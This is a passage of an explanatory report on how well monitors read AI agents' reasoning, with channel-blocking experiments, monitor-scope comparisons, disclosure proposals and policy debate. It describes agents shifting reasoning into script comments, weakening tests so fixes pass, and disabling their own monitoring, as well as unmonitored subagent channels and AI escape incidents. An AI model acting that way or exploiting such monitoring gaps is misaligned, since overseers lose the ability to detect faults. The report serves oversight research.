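| Channel | Success when blocked | Edit effect | Does the monitor read it? |
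|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 74% | 22% | Yes |
| Scripts and their printed results | 58% | 45% | Yes |
| Notes file | 71% | 35% | Yes, when the agent opens it |
| Context summary | 66% | 40% | Yes |
| Retrieved bug reports | 69% | 30% | Yes |
| Subagent's searches | 52% | 64% | **No, only the subagent's reply** |

The subagent's searches have the most influence by both measures, and the monitor never receives them.

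Removing the CoT seems to matter least. The success rate falls by 6 points, which could be noise, because with 200 jobs the difference between two success rates is uncertain by about 8 points either way. But in the runs without a CoT, the company finds that the comments in the agent's scripts have grown from an average of 30 tokens to 250. It repeats the test with a harness that rejects any script containing comments. Banning comments alone lowers the success rate by 1 point. Blocking both the CoT and the comments lowers it by 33 points, because the agent can no longer move its reasoning from one to the other.

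Next, the company compares monitor scopes on 400 episodes. In 100 of them, the main agent weakened a test so that its fix would pass. In another 100, the company had hidden a folder from the subagent's search, which made the fix wrong. The other 200 are sound.

| Monitor scope | Weakened tests caught | Hidden folders caught | Sound episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT only | 95 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 4 of 200 |
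| Actions only | 88 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 8 of 200 |
| Full context | 97 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 6 of 200 |
| Full context and subagent's record | 96 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 10 of 200 |

The CoT-only monitor has an excellent g-mean² on weakened tests (0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93), but on hidden folders its g-mean² is 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.03. The monitor is just as competent on hidden folders, but the main agent's CoT contains no sign that a folder is missing.

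If the company had labelled only the weakened tests, the full-context monitor would have scored 0.94, and adding the subagent's record would have lowered the score to 0.91. The company would then have had a reason, based on that drop, not to read the subagent's record, even though it was its most influential channel.

### Why the table has no total

The same table gives different percentages for how much of the agent's reasoning the monitor covers, depending on the measure. The monitor reads five of the six channels, or 83%. Those five account for 62 of the 90 points lost to blocking, or 69%, and for 73% of the summed edit effects.

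The losses add up to 90 points even though the agent had only 80 to lose. A fact that the subagent finds may pass through the notes and the summary before the agent uses it. Blocking any of the three then makes the same job fail, so the company counts that job three times. The same overcounting appears in real data from the app-testing agent, which passed 12 runs before any memory was blocked. Blocking its three kinds of memory one at a time reduced its passes by 12, 12 and 6, for a total of 30.

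Channels that can replace each other distort the sum in the opposite direction. The CoT and the comments account for a loss of 7 points when tested separately, but 33 when tested together. If the company treated them as one channel, the share of losses in channels the monitor reads would rise from 69% to 76%, even though the monitor would read the same material.

The company could divide the credit using a method from game theory that averages each channel's effect over every order in which the channels could be blocked. For six channels, that means testing 64 combinations on 200 jobs each, or 12,800 runs. The shares would add up to the total effect, but they would still depend on how the company had divided the system into rows. The table is more useful than any total for deciding what to monitor next. Here the obvious step is to send the subagent's record to the monitor.

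### When to run the tests again

The results apply to one version of the system, and any of the changes below can make them out of date.

| Change | What may happen | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It does more in its activations, or leaves more out of its CoT | Block and edit the CoT, then compare scopes |
| Different reasoning effort | The CoT gets shorter and the work moves into scripts or answers | Edit the CoT and scripts, and compare their lengths |
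| New tool | The system gains a place to compute or store things | Trace a planted fact, then block the tool |
| New memory feature | Conclusions carry over into later jobs | Trace a fact across two linked jobs, then edit the saved entry |
| Different summariser | Other facts and rules survive a summary | Plant a rule before the summary and check whether the agent still follows it |

A new model is the most important reason to retest. In AISI's tests before each release, Taylor and colleagues have tracked the properties that make models monitorable instead of assuming earlier results still hold. A company that uses a model on a provider's servers may not know when the model has changed, so it should also rerun a small fixed set of jobs every month.

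Blocking each of the six channels in turn on 200 bugs, plus one baseline run per bug, takes 1,400 runs. Editing each channel on 100 bugs, with a control for each edit, takes another 1,200. After a smaller change, the company can test only the affected channels and any others the model could use instead. If it uses the results to choose which edits to report, it should score those edits on separate runs, as Guan and colleagues do with their intervention tests.

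Coverage can also shrink during ordinary work. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A daily test would catch many such losses. The harness runs a short dummy job that puts a new code word in every channel the monitor should read, then checks that the code word from each channel reached the monitor. This check should run on a system the agents have no permission to change.

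## Decide what to disclose and when to stop relying on a monitor

When tests show that a monitor misses something important, the overseer can give the monitor access to the channel it missed, restrict that channel, narrow what the system may do, or stop citing the monitor as evidence of safety. The best response depends on the test results.

| Response | Test result that justifies it | Billing example |
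|---|---|---|
| Add a monitor | The channel changes many outcomes, people can read it, and a wider scope catches more faults | With the subagent's record, the monitor catches 81 of 100 hidden folders instead of 5 |
| Restrict the channel | Nobody can read the channel, and blocking it costs little success | The company replaces an encrypted context summary with a text one |
| Narrow what the system may do | The faults that still get through cost more than preventing them would | An engineer approves every change to payment code |
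| Stop citing the monitor | A clean verdict hardly changes the odds of a fault | The company stops telling customers that a monitor checks the agent's searches |

Restricting a channel helps only if the work moves somewhere a monitor can read, so the company should repeat its tests afterwards. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra. It can run the model with reasoning turned off but has no current plans to offer that setting, which would leave monitors only the model's actions to read.

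Whether to narrow the agent's permissions is partly a question of cost:

expected cost of missed faults = number of faults × (1 − detection rate) × cost of each fault

Suppose the billing agent makes 100 changes to payment code a month, 2 of them rest on an incomplete search, and each faulty change costs $5,000 if it isn't caught. A monitor that catches 5% of these faults leaves an expected loss of $9,500 a month, while one that catches 81% leaves $1,900. If an engineer could review all 100 changes for $6,000 and catch nearly every fault, the review would be worth paying for with the weaker monitor but not with the stronger one.

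This works for refunds, which the company can correct later. If the agent could delete the only copy of the payment records, a person should approve the deletion even if the monitor scores well. OpenAI used a similar rule for its own staff when it paused internal work with Astra that lacked the new safeguards, including monitoring of every run that uses tools, until the work complied.

### When a clean verdict stops counting as evidence

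A monitor's flag can reveal a fault even if the monitor misses most faults. Its silence is worth much less, and the value depends on both error rates:

odds of a fault after a clean verdict = odds before × (1 − true positive rate) / true negative rate

In the billing tests, the full-context monitor caught 5% of the hidden folders and passed 97% of the sound episodes. A clean verdict therefore multiplies the odds of a hidden folder by 0.95 / 0.97, or 0.98, so the company learns almost nothing from it. When the monitor is also given the subagent's record, the multiplier falls to 0.19 / 0.95, or 0.2. The company could cite the second monitor, but not the first, as evidence about incomplete searches.

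A small test can make a monitor look better than it is. If a monitor catches all of *n* planted faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Catching 30 out of 30 is therefore consistent with a miss rate of about 10%, and a company that wants to claim less than 1% needs its monitor to catch all of about 300 planted faults.

AI developers have to make a harder argument, because they need to rule out serious harm. They often make it in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes a safety case in which the developer shows that the model lacks dangerous capabilities without its chain of thought (CoT), and that a CoT monitor can detect any dangerous capability the CoT adds.

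If the model can do the dangerous task without a CoT, the argument for relying on the monitor fails, even if the monitor reads every CoT perfectly. Astra's long no-CoT time horizon makes it much harder to show that the model can't do the task this way, because a developer can't assume that a harmful task of a few hours is out of reach. The developer has to test that task with the CoT turned off and the model prevented from reasoning in tool arguments and comments.

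A developer that stops citing a monitor should usually keep running it. UK AISI divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it during use and investigating incidents afterwards. A CoT that is too incomplete to support a clean verdict may still help investigators, who can compare it with the rest of the record. The developer can also try to repair the CoT before it stops citing the monitor. The training method that Anwar and colleagues used on damaged CoTs also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose CoTs had not been degraded.

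The billing company also has to decide what to tell its own customers. "We monitor the agent's reasoning" is too vague to be useful. The company could tell them that a monitor with access to the subagent's record, tested last month on the current version, caught 96 of 100 weakened tests and 81 of 100 hidden folders, and that nobody reads the model's activations.

### What developers could disclose

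The company can't measure everything that affects its monitors, because only the developer knows the model's architecture and training. Several groups have proposed what developers should report, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, which published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* in January 2026.

| Proposal | What developers would report | Outside check | How developers would use the results |
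|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues, 2025 | Monitorability scores, methods and limitations, in system cards | None specified | Weigh the scores when deciding what to train and deploy |
| Frontier Model Forum, January 2026 | Scores in model cards "as appropriate" | None specified | Let the scores guide choices of algorithms, data and architecture |
| Redwood Research, September 2026 | Opaque serial depth, evidence about monitorability and a policy on architectures | Experts see unredacted results and run their own tests | Follow the published policy on trading performance against monitorability |

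Korbak and colleagues give examples of how a developer might use the scores. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. It might instead accept a small loss of monitorability if supervising the model's reasoning made the model much better aligned. The researchers leave open what level of monitorability is enough for safety in a given setting.

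The Forum makes looser recommendations. It asks developers to avoid training CoTs to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need a CoT for serial reasoning, but only "all else equal", and says other considerations may override its advice. The architecture preference applies only until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It is also a yes-or-no test, which a looped model can pass because it still needs text for a long enough chain of reasoning. A depth figure would show how much more reasoning the model can do before it needs text.

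Redwood wants reports on every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. That includes internal prototypes, because a company can drop a design more easily early in its research. An outside evaluator would verify the rough spread of depths across these models, without necessarily seeing the designs. Employee interviews and a way for employees to report false claims to the evaluator could be enough for this.

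A company could also protect its design by reporting its model's depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's, with both calculated by the same published method. Pachocki's statement about Astra used a comparison with GPT-4, whose depth outsiders can't calculate.

Redwood's other suggested measure compares how much a new method improves ability without a chain of thought (CoT) with how much it improves overall ability. If past models gained 1 point without a CoT for every 2 points overall, a method that adds 4 points overall should add about 2 without a CoT. If it adds 5 without a CoT, it disproportionately improves hidden reasoning. Companies would also disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into opaque designs. Sheffield and colleagues add that a company should say when it trains a model on the output of a much deeper one, because the new model could inherit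 some of the dangers without being as deep.

The demand for unredacted results matters because outside reviewers can get stuck without them, as Redwood Research did when it reviewed OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought.

UK AISI's advice is mostly about keeping oversight possible through detailed logs, text-based memory and investment in methods that read activations. These measures would help an investigator more than a score in a system card would, but they give the public less to compare.

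Neither the Forum nor Korbak and colleagues recommend publishing raw CoTs, since public scrutiny could push companies to tidy them up. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* instead recommends third-party access, alongside its four indicators. Its audit found that each indicator had already been reported by at least one leading developer, so reporting all four looks feasible.

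### OpenAI's limit has no number

In Astra's system card, OpenAI writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations. OpenAI doesn't specify the limit in the card or its change log, which runs to 29 September 2026. Gizmodo noted that OpenAI didn't explain how it might define the limit. OpenAI said it planned to share more about its approach in the coming months.

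The wording lets OpenAI continue in two ways as CoTs become less informative. Because the promise is about monitoring in general, OpenAI could make up for a weaker CoT with probes on activations or "confessions", in which a model reports its own misconduct. It could also go past the limit if it found another way to demonstrate alignment. Either might be reasonable, but without a number or a named test, outsiders can't tell whether the company has kept its promise.

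The choice of test would matter a great deal, because a limit tested only on long CoTs would miss much of the decline in monitorability from Sol to Astra. Astra's CoT monitorability is lower than Sol's at most CoT lengths but mostly recovers when its CoTs are long. At medium reasoning effort, where Astra writes far less than Sol, a CoT monitor did worse on Astra in almost every test environment. A limit should therefore apply at the settings people use. It should also specify the monitor, its scope, the detection rate it must reach at a fixed false alarm rate, and what the company will do if a model falls short.

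OpenAI says that if future models show similar declines, it would probably soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, argues that confidence should fall now, and expects that within a year CoT monitoring very probably won't be able to do what OpenAI uses it for. Lowering confidence now is the better rule for an overseer who has to sign off on a system today, because a drop in a monitor's detection rate already makes its results weaker evidence, whatever happens with the next model.

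Pachocki doesn't want developers to set such limits alone. He calls for widely mandated safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also says OpenAI will unilaterally withhold further scaling if needed.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Constantin reports that developers who follow the code send the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, the kind of monitorability report that Korbak and colleagues asked for. The regulator would have that report, but the billing company would still depend on what the developer chose to publish.

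The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products. According to The Stack, providers must design these systems to keep the logs needed to monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But a log can record every action without including any of the reasoning behind it.

California also has a frontier AI law, which requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit that law and the EU code. The framework has sections on reporting about models and on reporting critical safety incidents to outside bodies.

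Duties to report and keep logs can reveal that a model has become harder to monitor, but they don't limit how much harder it may become. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that better capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutability. They cite a series of incidents in 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, a false tip that Anthropic agents sent to a real police department, and a case in which Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several firms.

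A record of actions often isn't enough to determine who was responsible. Suppose the billing agent changes the refund code after a manager told it not to. The agent may have ignored the instruction, or the harness may have dropped it from a summary. The edit looks the same either way, but the developer might be at fault in one case and the billing company in the other. Without readable reasoning or a full record of what the agent received, a court would have little evidence to tell which happened.

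### Whether to limit opaque architectures

Some researchers want companies to agree on a limit on opaque reasoning before competition pushes them all to adopt it. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. They expected rivals to adopt looping and extend it until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps. Once one company profits from an opaque design, its competitors lose more by avoiding such designs, so an agreement is easiest to reach while these designs offer little advantage.

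That seems to be the case now. The looping study that Raschka described found savings of at most 18% in training compute, so a standard model would need up to about 1.2 times as much. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that coordination will probably fail if readable reasoning costs more than about three times as much as opaque reasoning. That threshold is a guess, and opaque designs might save more at frontier scale.

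The same post raises a serious problem for supporters of a limit. If an agreement held for a few years and then collapsed, companies might suddenly apply huge amounts of computing power to the designs it had banned, and overseers would face one large jump instead of a gradual change. The best reply is that the years before the collapse would still be useful, because people could study models they partly understand and use them for safety research. The delay would help much less if nobody used it to develop better ways of reading activations.

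Others think a limit on architecture wouldn't address most of the problem. Korbak attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence, and OpenAI's lifecycle study found that better pretraining alone improves a model's ability to reason without a CoT. Training can also make CoTs less trustworthy in any architecture. In CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the CoT's form or content 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture changes didn't cause this difference. On this view, companies should put their effort into other evidence, such as activation monitoring.

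Supporters of a limit can accept all of this and still have a strong case. Pretraining erodes monitorability gradually, while a single release with a full-bandwidth design could multiply the length of the longest hidden chain by the length of the text. OpenAI is confident about architecture only as it affects how well Astra controls its CoT, and its own study found that some architectural changes do improve no-CoT ability. The alternatives to CoT monitoring also aren't ready. The Forum judged in January that interpretability couldn't yet replace it, and Taylor and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May.

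Even people who want a limit disagree about what it should measure. A limit on design, such as a maximum NLS depth, lets a company reject a model before paying to train it. But it would have flagged DeepSeek-V4-Pro for a harmless balancing step, and it wouldn't detect a length penalty that removes the reasons from a CoT.

A limit on outcomes, such as a minimum detection rate, is closer to what an overseer cares about, and it applies whatever caused the decline. Its main weakness is that a company gets the result after it has spent the money, when it has the strongest reason to explain away a bad score. A required score also gives developers a motive to train CoTs that satisfy the test's monitor. A contributor to the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that relying only on such tests would lead people to overestimate safety.

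The contributor proposes committing to both kinds of limit. Restricting architectures would remove some of the pressure on monitorability and give interpretability research more time, while the tests would catch declines that have other causes. Redwood's proposal already offers a practical link between the two, since a large rise in depth could trigger a new monitorability assessment. Without waiting for the argument about Astra to end, a company could use depth to decide which designs need extra testing before a large training run, and detection rates to decide which finished models to deploy.
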